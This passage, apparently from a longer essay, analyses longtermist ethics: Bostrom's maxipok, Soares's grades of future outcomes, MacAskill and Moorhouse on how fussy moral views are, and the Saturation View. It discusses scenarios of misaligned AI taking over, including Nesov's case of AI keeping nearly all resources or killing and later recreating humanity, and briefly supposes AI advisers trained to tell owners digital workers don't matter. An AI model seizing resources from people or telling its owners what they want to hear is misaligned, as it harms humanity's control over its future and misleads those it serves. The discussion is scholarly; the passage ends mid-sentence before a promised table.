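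Bostrom later suggested that anyone pursuing the impartial good should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule *maxipok*. An *existential catastrophe* is either the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Such a loss could come from a permanent world dictatorship, or from an AI that took over and filled the universe with something worthless, even if it kept some humans alive.

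The rule is easiest to defend if every future is worth either 0 or 1. If the chance of a worthless future is *p*, the expected value is 1 − *p*, and the only way to raise it is to lower *p*. *Why I do not have bimodal prediction on future value* rejects a popular version of this picture, in which everything depends on *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people want it to. If nobody has solved alignment when the decisive AI arrives, everyone dies, and otherwise something close to utopia follows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that this all-or-nothing view is common among people who expect *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

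People who hold this view often sum up their forecasts in a single number, *p(doom)*. If surviving futures vary in value, that number leaves out how good they are likely to be. Two people could both put p(doom) at 20%, while one expects survivors to achieve 95% of what is possible and the other expects 10%. Counting doom as zero, the first would put the expected value of the future at 76% of what is possible and the second at 8%.

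### Soares's grades

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk non-profit, is closer to the first of these two people. In 2022 he and his colleague Rob Bensinger sorted futures into seven grades. The grades concern everything people could reach before cosmic expansion or the well-defended borders of an alien civilisation stopped them. The last column below shows Soares's odds, converted to percentages, in a scenario where people never build superintelligence and neither aliens nor alien machines ever conquer them.

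| Grade | Definition | Chance if humans stay in charge without superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the achievable value | 14% |
| Weak utopia | Less than 95%, but at least as good as filling reachable space with glorious human civilisations | 68% |
| Pretty good | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% |
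| Conscious meh | Worse than "pretty good" but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% |
| Unconscious meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as is physically possible | Near 0 |

Soares doubts that humans without superintelligence would stay in control. He gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower them, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would, and a 20% chance that humans would keep their part of the universe.

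If people instead build a superintelligence and succeed in aiming it at what they would ideally want, he puts the chance of a strong utopia at about 100%. If they build one with the wrong goals, he puts the chance of a universe with little or no conscious experience at about 90%, and the chance of a net positive future at about 10%. In a fourth scenario, a random alien species that has solved its own alignment problem gets the universe. He is very unsure how that would go, but guesses that it would be much better than an empty universe and much worse than what humans would do alone. He gives strong dystopia almost no chance in any of the four scenarios. He says all these numbers are rough guesses.

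The names of the grades can mislead. Even a "pretty good" future is as good as one that fills all of reachable space with happy lives. On a linear view, common-sense utopia, with its hundred billion people, would therefore be only a "conscious meh". A "weak utopia" might contain 94% of the achievable value or a thousandth of it. Soares guesses that giving up superintelligence would make the future worse by orders of magnitude, so his 68% chance of a weak utopia is less optimistic than it sounds.

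He also expects a large drop in value at each step from aligned superintelligence to humans alone, then to random aliens, then to misaligned AI. His forecast has two groups rather than four only because he thinks people will certainly build superintelligence if they last long enough, which rules out humans alone, and that aliens are too far away to matter soon.

Soares's near-certainty of utopia comes mostly from how he describes success. Many researchers call an AI aligned if it tries to do what its designers intend, and companies mostly train their systems to carry out the tasks users give them. A perfectly obedient AI of this kind could spend a thousand years maximising one company's profits. Soares distinguishes the easier alignment problem of getting an AI to stop others from building dangerous AIs from the hard one of aiming it at open-ended goals. He hopes that solving the first would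 give humanity as long as it needed to solve the second. But during that time people would have to choose what to aim for, and his 100% applies only after they have chosen well.

Soares gives two reasons to expect little of value from a misaligned AI. First, aliens would have evolved under pressures similar to those that shaped humans, so their values might overlap with ours, whereas developers train AI to perform well on chosen tasks. Second, he suspects that consciousness is an accident of evolutionary history that a machine built to be clever would lack. He is about 90% confident that fewer than 1% of hundreds of randomly produced superintelligences would be conscious. He says he hasn't set out the theory of consciousness behind this figure, so others have little reason to share his confidence.

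*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* disputes the assumption that a future controlled by unaligned AIs is worthless. It argues that if minds getting what they want is what matters, an AI that gets what it wants counts too, and alignment research isn't clearly valuable to a utilitarian. The essay concedes that alignment would matter a great deal if it made future minds more likely to be conscious. A commenter on the essay adds that newly created beings could far outnumber the machines doing economic work, so the comparison should depend almost entirely on who would choose to create beings with good lives. This is a better reason to care who is in control than the claim that unaligned AIs can't have valuable lives, because it doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness.

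### Survival with a sliver of the resources

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov predicts that if AI development continues on its present course, AI systems will keep almost all reachable resources and leave humanity a tiny share, on which people could live extremely well. He considers this the most likely outcome, ahead of both extinction and utopia.

Nesov's argument requires only that the AI systems care slightly about people. Farmers make animals suffer because they want something from them, but a mature superintelligence would have no use for humans and so no reason to treat them badly. It would only have to decide whether to spare them some matter and energy. Nesov compares this to humans discovering a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't want to let the octopuses die out if saving them were safe and took very few resources. Because AI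 developers train language models on human writing, he thinks the models might acquire a similar attitude.

One commenter objects that the balance is fragile, because AI systems that cared slightly less about people would use the resources for something else, and systems that cared slightly more would share power. Another recalls Yudkowsky's argument about a swarm of collectors around the Sun. Earth receives about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's light, so leaving that light alone would be like someone with $4 billion giving away $2, but billionaires mostly don't give $2 to strangers who ask for it.

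Nesov replies that billionaires couldn't afford to satisfy everyone with an equally good claim, whereas humanity is a single, conspicuous case. People spend something on endangered species, and a similar fraction of an AI civilisation's resources would be plenty for humanity. That is plausible once AI systems have spread through space. Early on, however, they would have to build on Earth, and keeping it habitable could slow them down. Nesov accepts that a sufficiently stingy AI might kill everyone now alive and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. He would count that as preserving humanity's future, but few people alive today would call it survival.

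A tiny share could be very large by ordinary standards. If AI systems left humanity only the Sun, people would have about 10⁻²⁰ of the starlight in the reachable galaxies. Split among ten billion people, the Sun's output would still give each person thousands of times as much power as all of humanity uses now.

An easygoing liberal could call this a wonderful outcome, as long as the AI systems let people live as they chose. So could someone with a bounded view on which one happy solar system comes close to the maximum possible value. People who hold the ownership view would be more worried, because everyone would depend permanently on the goodwill of the owners. On a linear view, the outcome is almost as bad as extinction unless the AI systems do something valuable with the rest of the resources, and by Bostrom's definition it may well be an existential catastrophe. Nesov himself regards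 it as a great loss, because humans in that world could never grow into minds as powerful as the ones ruling them, and in the very distant future their small stock of energy would run out sooner.

The sliver separates survival from human control, which the survival view usually treats together. If humanity survives without control, someone who cares mainly about how a typical person lives still gets most of what they want, while someone with a linear view gets almost nothing.

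Nesov concludes that people should pause AI development, for 1,000 years if necessary, since almost any delay would lose less than giving away nearly everything. Some other disaster might strike during the pause, but he argues that almost all the serious risks on that timescale are man-made, and that a world able to agree on a pause could probably manage those too. This argument is too quick, because monitoring every laboratory that could make a virus is a different task from monitoring a few large chip factories, and a pause would have to hold for centuries. He admits that a pause could hurt people now alive, because AI might have extended their lives.

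### What two groups would require

*Beyond Existential Risk* separates two ways of doing good. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if people avoid it, and let a catastrophe be worth 0. If an action changes these from *P*₀ and *K*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₁, the gain in expected value is

(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if there is no catastrophe.

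Following Maxipok means looking only at the first term, which can lead to a bad choice. Suppose terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century, and a strong world government would remove that risk but permanently make civilisation 5% less valuable by suppressing freedom and diversity. The first term is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the second is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05, so the government would do more harm than good.

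The example depends on the risk being temporary. If the same 1% risk recurred every century, the chance of surviving six centuries without the government would be about 94%, so the government, which keeps 95% of the value, would be the better choice. Following maxipok is a mistake here only if people can expect to become safe within a few centuries in a way that sacrifices less value.

Maxipok would be right about the most important decisions if likely futures fell into two tight groups, no action could produce a future outside them, people could shift the odds between the groups, and differences within each group were tiny compared with the gap between the groups. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls the claim about the two groups *Dichotomy*.

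Most of the doubt is about the upper group. Forethought's *Is Eutopia the Default Outcome* describes several ways survivors might reach a near-best future. So many kinds of future might count as near-best that most societies would reach one. If only a narrow range counts, people might still reach it by coming to agree about what is good, or by compromising with the few who are right about it.

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. On this view, a society that had reached 1% of the possible value would nearly always go on to reach, say, 90%. *Beyond Existential Risk* responds with the example of an immortal dictator who controls everything. He might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it for fear of changing his mind. The example works well because an ordinary selfish person with enough power could produce this outcome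 without any mistake or bad luck.

Outcomes could also fall into two groups if value has a low ceiling, because almost any decent surviving society would then be near it. A low ceiling fits common intuitions, since few people would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But value could have a ceiling and no floor. The worst futures would then be much further below zero than the best are above it, and survival could have negative expected value. One reply is that people whose lives are worse than death could end them, so such lives would never be common. This reply has some force for free adults but very little for digital minds whose owners have disabled that option.

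The third argument is that the best use of resources may be so much better than any other that a civilisation either devotes itself to that use or achieves almost nothing. But different groups may divide the resources, and the total value would then be roughly proportional to the share devoted to the best use, which could be anything from none to all.

Dividing resources among a very large number of groups could support the survival view if the groups chose independently. Across a billion independent societies, good and bad choices would average out, so the total would be easy to predict and hard to influence. Survival until the division would then matter most. But the societies would all descend from the same few founders, so their choices wouldn't be independent, and changing what the founders valued could move the average a long way.

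Moral uncertainty also produces intermediate scores. Someone who gives equal weight to the two views on which common-sense utopia scores 0.8 and 0.0001 would score it at about 0.4, if averaging across views makes sense.

Even if outcomes did not fall into two groups, maxipok would be a good rule if extinction were the only event today with lasting effects. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that people may soon make other permanent decisions, including what rights to give digital minds and how to divide space. It recommends delaying some of these decisions, for example with a temporary ban on claiming resources in space or treaties that lapse unless governments renew them.

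### Whether this attacks too strict a version

The paper tests a demanding form of the rule, which says that in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that does nearly as much good as possible overall must also do nearly as much as possible to prevent existential catastrophe. In the paper's example, an action that achieves 90% of the maximum overall gain would have to achieve at least 88% of the maximum gain from preventing catastrophe.

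Critics object that Bostrom never claimed this much. He called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, and a rule of thumb can be useful without always being right. A single example of a bad world government doesn't show that people should drop the rule, because that would require offering another rule they could follow with better results.

One critic proposes a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most lasting decisions that lead away from the best futures would leave people with less than 10% of the value they could otherwise have had. Those decisions would then be existential catastrophes too, so following Maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. This version is more plausible because "most" allows for exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between good and bad owners.

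But it also narrows the disagreement. If any future worth less than 10% of the best is a catastrophe, then so is a future worth 7%, which is within the range MacAskill expects on average if humanity survives. A follower of maxipok would then have to work on improving values and institutions, as MacAskill recommends. The two would still disagree about whether to put much effort into turning a future worth 50% into one worth 60%.

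Whether or not the arguments above hold, Maxipok has the practical advantage of being easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia could all agree not to end the world, but they are unlikely to agree on which values should last forever. Opponents can also see a campaign to improve the future as an attempt to control it.

### Two points against seventy-two

In MacAskill's comparison, the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future is worth 10% of the best feasible one. If the best feasible future is worth 100 points, making survival certain adds 2 points of expected value, and perfecting a surviving future adds 72. Doing both adds 92, which is 18 more than the sum of the separate gains.

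The ratio of 36 compares two complete successes, which nobody can achieve. For smaller steps, the answer depends on what kind of step the same effort could buy:

| What the same effort buys | Gain from survival | Gain from a better future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the remaining gap | 0.02 points | 0.72 points | 36 |
| 1 percentage point | 0.1 points | 0.8 points | 8 |
| A 1% relative increase | 0.08 points | 0.08 points | 1 |

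Someone who could cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 19% would therefore do as much good as someone who raised the value of a surviving future from 10% to 10.125%. Nobody knows how to check whether they have done the second, though it sounds easy. People working on pandemics can count vaccines and measure how fast laboratories detect a new virus, but those trying to improve the values of a civilisation millions of years from now have no similar test. They might also make things worse by promoting the wrong values.

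The improvement also has to last. If a change in today's institutions had a one-in-ten chance of lasting, the advantage of 8 in the second row would fall to 0.8, and work on survival would be slightly better. But work on survival has the same problem, since preventing extinction this century achieves much less if another disaster is likely in the next.

Soares would reject the starting numbers. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe were only 20%, but a future that avoided it were worth 95% of the best possible, the bottom of his range for a strong utopia, the expected value would be 19% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise that by 76 percentage points, while making perfect use of the future would raise it by only 1. He and MacAskill therefore disagree mainly about how well things would go after people built superintelligence and kept control of it.

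The calculation also depends on whether Nesov's sliver counts as survival. Suppose "survival" means only that humans exist, and that half of surviving futures are slivers worth almost nothing and the other half are worth 20%. The average is still 10%, as in MacAskill's example. Preventing every sliver would raise that average to 20% and add 8 points to the future's expected value, four times the gain from preventing every extinction. Someone with a linear view could then accept the comparison and still spend their career on keeping AI under human control.

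## How much value depends on the way resources are used

The disagreement between Soares and MacAskill about how well survivors would do is partly about ethics rather than forecasting. If many ways of using a galaxy are about equally good, survivors will do well almost whatever they choose. But if only a few ways come close to the best, people could be rich, free and content and still miss most of the possible value.

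### Value as a product of several factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill think only a few possible futures are close to the best one, and illustrate this with a simple model. A future gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of several issues, and its value is the product of the scores, so a single low score is enough to make that value low. In their example, six issues score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021. Without the 0.03, the product would be 0.71.

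They compare this to the life of someone who has good friends, money and physical health but suffers from severe depression. That person is one problem away from an excellent life, but may not be much happier than the average person.

In the model, each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and no score affects another. Each averages ½, so the mean value with *N* factors is (½)^*N*. With five factors, the mean is about 0.031, three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, and the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48. Moorhouse and MacAskill give 0.48 as the value of the best feasible future, but their definition uses the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64.

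| Number of factors | Mean value | Best feasible future | Mean as a share of best feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.92 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.64 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.9% |

With five factors, about one future in 160 is mostly great. The 5% in the table happens to match the low end of MacAskill's 5% to 10% estimate in Forethought's essay on convergence. But his estimate accounts for people who deliberately try to bring about the best future, and the model doesn't.

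### Three choices that could each lose most of the value

One such factor is population size. Suppose the same resources could support either 1,000 people with a lifetime wellbeing of 10 each or 20 people with 100 each. On the total view, the larger population is worth 10,000 and the smaller one 2,000, so choosing the smaller one loses 80% of the value. A *critical-level view* subtracts a fixed threshold from each person's wellbeing before adding up the results. With a threshold of 12, the smaller population is worth 1,760 and the larger one −2,000, which is worse than having no people.

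How much value resources produce also depends on how digital minds are treated. Owners might run a mind for one task and then delete it. On a critical-level view, adding a life makes the world worse if its total wellbeing falls below a threshold. Such a short life might fall below it even if the mind enjoyed it, and billions of them would then make the world worse. If death is bad in itself, deleting the minds would be a further loss. People who profit from digital workers would also have a motive to believe that the workers don't matter, and might train their AI advisers to agree.

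People would also have to decide what wellbeing is. Hedonists think it consists of good experiences, objective-list theorists add things such as knowledge and friendship, and preference-satisfaction theorists think it consists of getting what you want. Engineers could design minds that did very well by one of these theories and badly by the others, such as minds that got everything they wanted but felt almost nothing.

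Suppose each of these three choices has three options, one of which is right, and the other two each preserve only 1% of the value. People who chose at random would achieve about 4% of the possible value on average, and nearly all of that would come from the 1-in-27 chance of getting all three right. Real people wouldn't choose at random, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that no option is safe on every reasonable moral view.

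They also argue that grave moral errors are normal. For most of history, societies accepted slavery or the subjection of women, and often the wrong wasn't obvious even to the victims. On most moral views today, the present world has some terrible fault. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, over 100 times the number of homicides, and cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. This is good evidence that societies make serious mistakes without noticing. It is weaker evidence that the different parts of a world's value multiply together, because a world can contain a terrible wrong and still keep most of its other value.

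### Changing the model's assumptions

Nobody has measured these scores, and the results depend heavily on the assumed range. If each of the five scores fell between 0.8 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1, the mean value would be 0.59.

They also depend on the five scores being independent. Suppose the scores were always equal, because the same institutions decided every issue equally well. The mean value would rise from 1/32 to 1/6, and 13% of futures would be mostly great, even though the average score on each issue would still be ½. Moorhouse, posting as finm, makes the same point about correlated factors in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary he wrote with MacAskill. Some correlation seems likely, since people who reason carefully about population size would probably also reason carefully about digital minds.

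If the scores were added instead, a complete failure on one issue would remove at most a fifth of the total. The average of the five scores would have a mean of 0.5, and about 62% of futures would be mostly great. Multiplication is the better model for some pairs of factors. On the total view, for example, value is the number of people times their average wellbeing. Multiplication is less convincing for happiness and diversity, because a happy but uniform world still seems to have a lot of value. The multiplicative model therefore shows how a few independent mistakes could ruin a future, but it doesn't show that this is likely.

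The model also excludes futures worse than extinction. James Brobin considers this a major mistake in his *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* (2026). People could make the future worse than extinction without meaning to, for instance by spreading wild animal suffering to other planets or denying moral consideration to digital minds. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says the essays left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that he and MacAskill don't consider them negligible or very unlikely.

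If the score for digital minds can range from −1 to 1, the mean value of the future falls to 0, and half of all futures are worse than extinction. When that score is negative, high scores on other factors make the future worse, because a vast and stable civilisation can mistreat more minds for longer than a small one. Brobin concludes that some attempts to improve the future could do harm, especially those that increase humanity's power. But the model breaks down if every score can be negative, because multiplying two negative scores gives a positive value, so two disasters would count as a good outcome.

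He also thinks MacAskill understates what the argument implies, because with hundreds of factors an average future might achieve only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one, and improving the future could be astronomically more important than survival. This overlooks how small the value of the best feasible future would be too. With 100 factors, the mean value is about 8 × 10⁻³¹ and the best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile, has a value of about 8 × 10⁻³⁰, so the average is a tenth of the best feasible future. A typical future achieves less than a hundred-trillionth of it. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* asks whether anything important happens in the best 0.01% of futures. Hardly anything does with five factors, but with 100 those futures account for about 99.9% of the expected value. This is why the average is so much higher than the typical future, and it makes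 the best feasible future a poor measure of what is possible.

Carl Shulman objects to this kind of reasoning in the same discussion, arguing that if the future's value depends on a great many factors, people will get most of them wrong whatever anyone does now. Someone might raise that value tenfold, from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the optimum, but this would achieve far less than preventing a dictator from ruining a world otherwise heading for the optimum. MacAskill replies that this is true with 100 factors but perhaps not with five, and that someone could focus on worlds where everything is right except one factor. If the other four factors each score 1, raising the fifth from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.5 to the value of the future, compared with about 0.03 if the other four each score 0.5.

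### Which moral views are fussy

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an argument that doesn't depend on multiplying scores. They imagine that humanity survives but people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. They call a moral view fussy if it counts very few of the resulting futures, say fewer than 1%, as mostly great. They then ask which kinds of view are fussy.

On a linear view, each region of space adds value independently of what happens elsewhere. There must then be some best way to arrange a given amount of matter and energy, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. The arrangement might be a planet that lasts for aeons, or a computer the size of a sugar cube running a brief moment of bliss. A mostly-great future needs most of the reachable resources to be in nearly the best arrangement, which is a very demanding standard. *The case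 for trying to make good futures better* notes that using only half of the resources in space optimally loses as much value as a 50% chance of extinction, if survival would otherwise lead to a near-best future.

Whether a bounded view is more forgiving than a linear one depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, including any alien civilisations, the view is as fussy as a linear one, provided there are many such civilisations. Suppose value is *w*/(*w* + 1), where *w* is the total amount of good. Suppose also that aliens already supply *w* = 1, and humanity could add at most a millionth. If people add half of that, they get 50.00001% of the gain they could have made, because humanity's part of the curve is so short that it is practically straight. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the universe very likely does contain many other civilisations, because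 it may be far larger than the part we can see, or even infinite.

A ceiling could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. Common-sense utopia could then come close to the maximum, depending on how the view combines good and bad things. One method puts the total good and the total bad through the curve separately, then subtracts. Suppose the ceiling is 1, a wonderful civilisation around one star has a value of 0.5, and an equally bad one has a value of −0.5. Now suppose people fill all 10²² reachable stars with joy, except for one star where there is misery. The same fraction of the world's $400 trillion of wealth would be about four millionths of a cent. Yet the good things are worth almost exactly 1 and the bad ones −0.5, so the total is just below 0.5, which is too low for Moorhouse and MacAskill to count the future as mostly great.

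On this view, a good future therefore depends on preventing bad things, but not on finding the best use of resources. If the worst futures are much worse than the best ones are good, even less misery would spoil the future. But it is hard to believe that misery around one star could cancel half the value of a universe full of joy, and this counts against the view. The commenter OscarD raises another difficulty, that anyone counting good and bad things separately must decide whether to add up moments, whole lives or galaxies.

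The other method subtracts the bad from the good before applying the curve. Even if 40% of the stars held misery, the remaining surplus of joy would be worth almost 1. This is the only easygoing view in the classification. It implies, oddly, that if half the stars in use held joy and half held misery, adding common-sense utopia around one more star would raise the total from 0 to 0.5 and make the future mostly great.

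| What levels off | What a mostly-great future needs | Type of view |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (value is linear) | Most reachable resources, in nearly the best arrangement | Fussy |
| The value of the whole universe | The same in practice, if there are many other civilisations | Fussy |
| Humanity's contribution, with good and bad counted separately | Almost no bad things anywhere | Fussy |
| Humanity's contribution, with bad subtracted from good first | Clearly more good than bad | Easygoing |

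A ceiling on humanity's contribution can also conflict with making the universe better. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the rest of the universe is worth 0 or 2. One plan adds 1 either way, for a total of 1 or 3. Another adds 3.1 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 0.9 if it is worth 2, for a total of 3.1 or 1.1. The second plan gives the universe better prospects, because all these totals are equally likely and its higher and lower totals each beat the first plan's by 0.1. Someone who applies the curve only to humanity's contribution can still prefer the first plan because its contribution is steady. This is a serious problem for someone who claims to care about how good the universe is.

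OscarD suggests multiplying average wellbeing by a measure of population that levels off. One more happy galaxy would then barely change the value of a balanced universe. MacAskill replies that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a similar view, and agrees that it avoids the sudden jump. But the curve would still have to apply only to the difference humanity makes, or it would be almost a straight line. Near-term extinction would also probably look very good on OscarD's version, because it puts no limit on how bad a future can be.

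Three of the four kinds of view are fussy, but that doesn't make fussiness three times as likely to be correct. Someone confident that common-sense utopia is nearly ideal has a reason to accept the fourth view despite its problems. The classification does show that good futures can be hard to reach even if value has a ceiling.

### How much better the best uses might be

The case for linear views being fussy depends partly on how much better the best use of resources is than other uses. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the distribution of value to have a fat tail, and point to the fat tails in wealth, city sizes, scientific citations and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes. If the value of an arrangement depends on several qualities multiplied together, its distribution would be fat-tailed too. The analogies are reasonable, but none of them measures how good anything is in itself.

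For experiences, they cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky, who said something similar about the bliss before his epileptic fits. They suspect both men were exaggerating.

*The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023) proposes that the strongest pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest. The best evidence for this is a small survey in which 97 adults recalled their most intense and second most intense experiences of each kind. Over half said the most intense was at least twice as intense as the second. If intensity halved with each step down the list, the top experience would be 128 times as intense as the one seven steps below it.

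Respondents also scored their top two experiences on a scale from 0 to 10, and more than 85% described a larger gap between the two than their scores implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people use such scales fairly evenly up to about 8, then squeeze everything more intense into the last few points. In simulations, a fat-tailed distribution fitted the answers better than a narrow one.

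The survey provides only tentative support, and even that depends on people accurately rating feelings they remember. It is still useful for measuring value-efficiency because a brain uses about 20 watts whether its owner is bored or ecstatic, so for a hedonist, a more intense pleasure produces more value for roughly the same energy. But a 100-fold difference among human experiences is very weak evidence about minds that nobody has built, and someone who values friendship or justice would need different evidence.

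A linear view can be fussy even if the value of different uses of resources has no extreme tail. If typical uses were just under half as good as the best one, a universe devoted to them would fall short of mostly great. Christiano's claim that altruists with 1% of resources could produce most of the value depends more on an extreme tail, because it requires their uses to be about 100 times as good as other people's.

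Moorhouse and MacAskill add that being unsure whether the tail is fat is enough to make the expected distribution fat-tailed. Suppose the best use is equally likely to be 2 or 1,000 times as good as an ordinary one. Ordinary use then achieves 50% of the best in the first case and 0.1% in the second, which averages about 25%. The average ratio is 501, which would wrongly suggest that ordinary use wastes 99.8% of the possible value. Uncertainty therefore makes the best use look very valuable in expectation without making it likely that ordinary use wastes nearly everything.

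### Being unsure which view is right

A person who gives some weight to every view has to decide how much weight each one gets. Two hypothetical options in *No Easy Eutopia* show how much this matters. The cautious option offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, and the bolder one offers a 70% chance of a near-best future and a 10% chance of dystopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them using a linear view, a view that limits both how good and how bad a future can be, and a view that limits how good a future can be but barely limits how bad, with the worst future worth −10,000.

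One way to compare the options is to give the three views equal weight and score extinction as 0 and the best feasible future as 1. If the dystopia is as bad as possible, the cautious option is then worth about 0.53 and the bolder one about −333. Nearly all of that difference comes from the view that sets almost no limit on how bad a future can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer two other methods because this choice of scale is arbitrary.

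One way to compare the views is to rescale them so that each has the same spread of values across possible outcomes. The cautious option then comes out slightly better than the bolder one. The other way is to match pairs of views where they seem to agree. The linear view and the one with almost no floor treat suffering alike, and the two views with ceilings treat good futures alike. Combining these comparisons makes the bolder option much better.

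With either method, the linear view has the most influence on choices among futures that are better than extinction. Someone who thinks an easygoing view is fairly likely to be right may therefore still have to act as if a fussy view were right. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention one possible objection, that someone who didn't yet know the size of the universe might want to save the linear view's influence for universes where people could create far more value than in this one. They don't consider any of these methods settled.

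### The Saturation View

On nearly every standard view of population ethics, the best future contains as many copies of one kind of life as resources allow. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill presents a theory he developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, which implies that such a future would be a great waste.

MacAskill shows why standard views favour copies. If a world is full of different people who all live excellent lives, raising everyone to the level of the happiest would improve it. Replacing them all with copies of the happiest person would then leave the number of people at each level of wellbeing unchanged. So if only wellbeing matters, the world of copies must be just as good as the improved world, and therefore better than the original varied one. MacAskill finds this hard to accept. He thinks most people offered an extremely long life would rather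 have many different wonderful experiences than repeat the best one forever, even if they could never get bored.

In his alternative, all possible kinds of experience are points on a map, with similar kinds close together. A good experience lights up its own point and a small area around it. Each further copy of the experience adds less light, and no point can exceed a certain brightness. The value of a world is the total brightness from good experiences minus the total from bad ones.

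If *x* units of wellbeing at one point on the map produce *x*/(*x* + 1) units of light, and none of it spreads to neighbouring points, then eight units at a single point produce 0.89 units of light, while one unit at each of eight points produces 4 in total. MacAskill's own simplified version has nine kinds of experience and includes the spread. In that version, copies of one kind can't be worth more than 6, however many there are, while a varied world can approach 9. In the full theory, each experience lights only a tiny part of the map, so a universe filled with copies of one blissful experience, which a linear hedonist might consider ideal, would achieve almost none of the possible value.

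Under this theory, no single arrangement is best, so societies that disagreed about how to live could each contribute something the others didn't, as long as their members had good experiences. Compared with a linear view, value could therefore depend less on which good lives people choose, but much more on how varied those lives are. Scale would still matter, because MacAskill thinks that approaching the maximum value would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. Value also grows almost linearly with the number of similar experiences until there are a great many of them. Because value has upper and lower limits, a tiny chance of an enormous gain can't outweigh every certain good.

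If the universe is infinite, however, other civilisations may already have produced every kind of good experience, and nothing people do could then make the world better. MacAskill leans towards a mathematical fix in which another good experience always adds an infinitely small amount of value. People could then rank their options, but such a small gain is a strange result for a theory meant to explain why a varied future would be so valuable.

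Commenters on MacAskill's post object that the number of similar people elsewhere shouldn't affect how much a life matters. Tobias Häberli points out that torture is just as bad for its victim when others have already suffered something similar. Paolo Lammens thinks the appeal of variety is an illusion, because people who imagine a world of copies imagine being bored in it, even though everyone's wellbeing is fixed in the example.

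Lammens also criticises how the theory avoids the *repugnant conclusion*, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any population of excellent ones. MacAskill avoids it by assuming that barely good experiences can light only a limited part of the map. He gives some support for this assumption by suggesting that some experiences, such as creative insight, may never be barely good. But he also says he chose parts of the map's structure because they give acceptable results, and Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises the theory for fitting the map to its creators' intuitions. Most moral theories rest partly on intuitions, but a map built this way is weak evidence about cases where people's intuitions differ.

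MacAskill considers suffering the theory's biggest problem. If the region for some kind of torment is already nearly saturated, adding much more of it makes the world almost no worse, so a small pleasure for someone else could outweigh it. A reader of Forethought's newsletter gives an extreme case. If the relevant regions of bliss and torment were already saturated, it could be good to move infinitely many people from eternal bliss to eternal torment so that one person could eat an M&M.

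MacAskill would reduce the problem by setting the limits so high that only astronomical numbers of near-copies could reach them. He also replies that other views with a floor have similar consequences. Suppose someone thinks the universe is equally likely to be empty or to already contain an enormous amount of suffering. She can take an action that adds one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If she maximises expected value, any view with a floor implies that she should take the action when the existing suffering is great enough. But without a floor, a chance of suffering, however small, can outweigh a near-certain utopia if the suffering is great enough.

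## What share of the surplus owners would spend on moral ends

A few uses of resources may be far better than ordinary ones, but owners who care only about themselves have little reason to look for them. A lot therefore depends on what share of the surplus its owners would spend on moral ends. Rich people today spend only a small share of their wealth this way. That share could rise as people grow much richer, because each extra dollar people spend on themselves benefits them less than the one before.

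### The argument from diminishing returns

Suppose an owner divides her wealth *W* between her own consumption *c* and moral spending *m*, and chooses the split with the highest value of

log(*c*) + *a* × *m*

The logarithm means that each doubling of her consumption adds the same amount to her satisfaction, so going from one house to two matters as much to her as going from ten to twenty. Every dollar she spends on moral ends adds the same amount, *a*, however much she has already spent. If she pays to cure sick children, for example, the millionth cure matters as much to her as the first.

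An extra dollar of consumption adds 1/*c*. She spends on herself until this falls to *a*, which happens when *c* = 1/*a*, and gives away everything above that. Once her wealth exceeds 1/*a*, the share she gives is

1 − 1/(*aW*)

which approaches 100% as she gets richer. The table compares two owners. One consumes $10 million before she starts giving. The other cares a thousand times less about moral ends, so he consumes $10 billion first.

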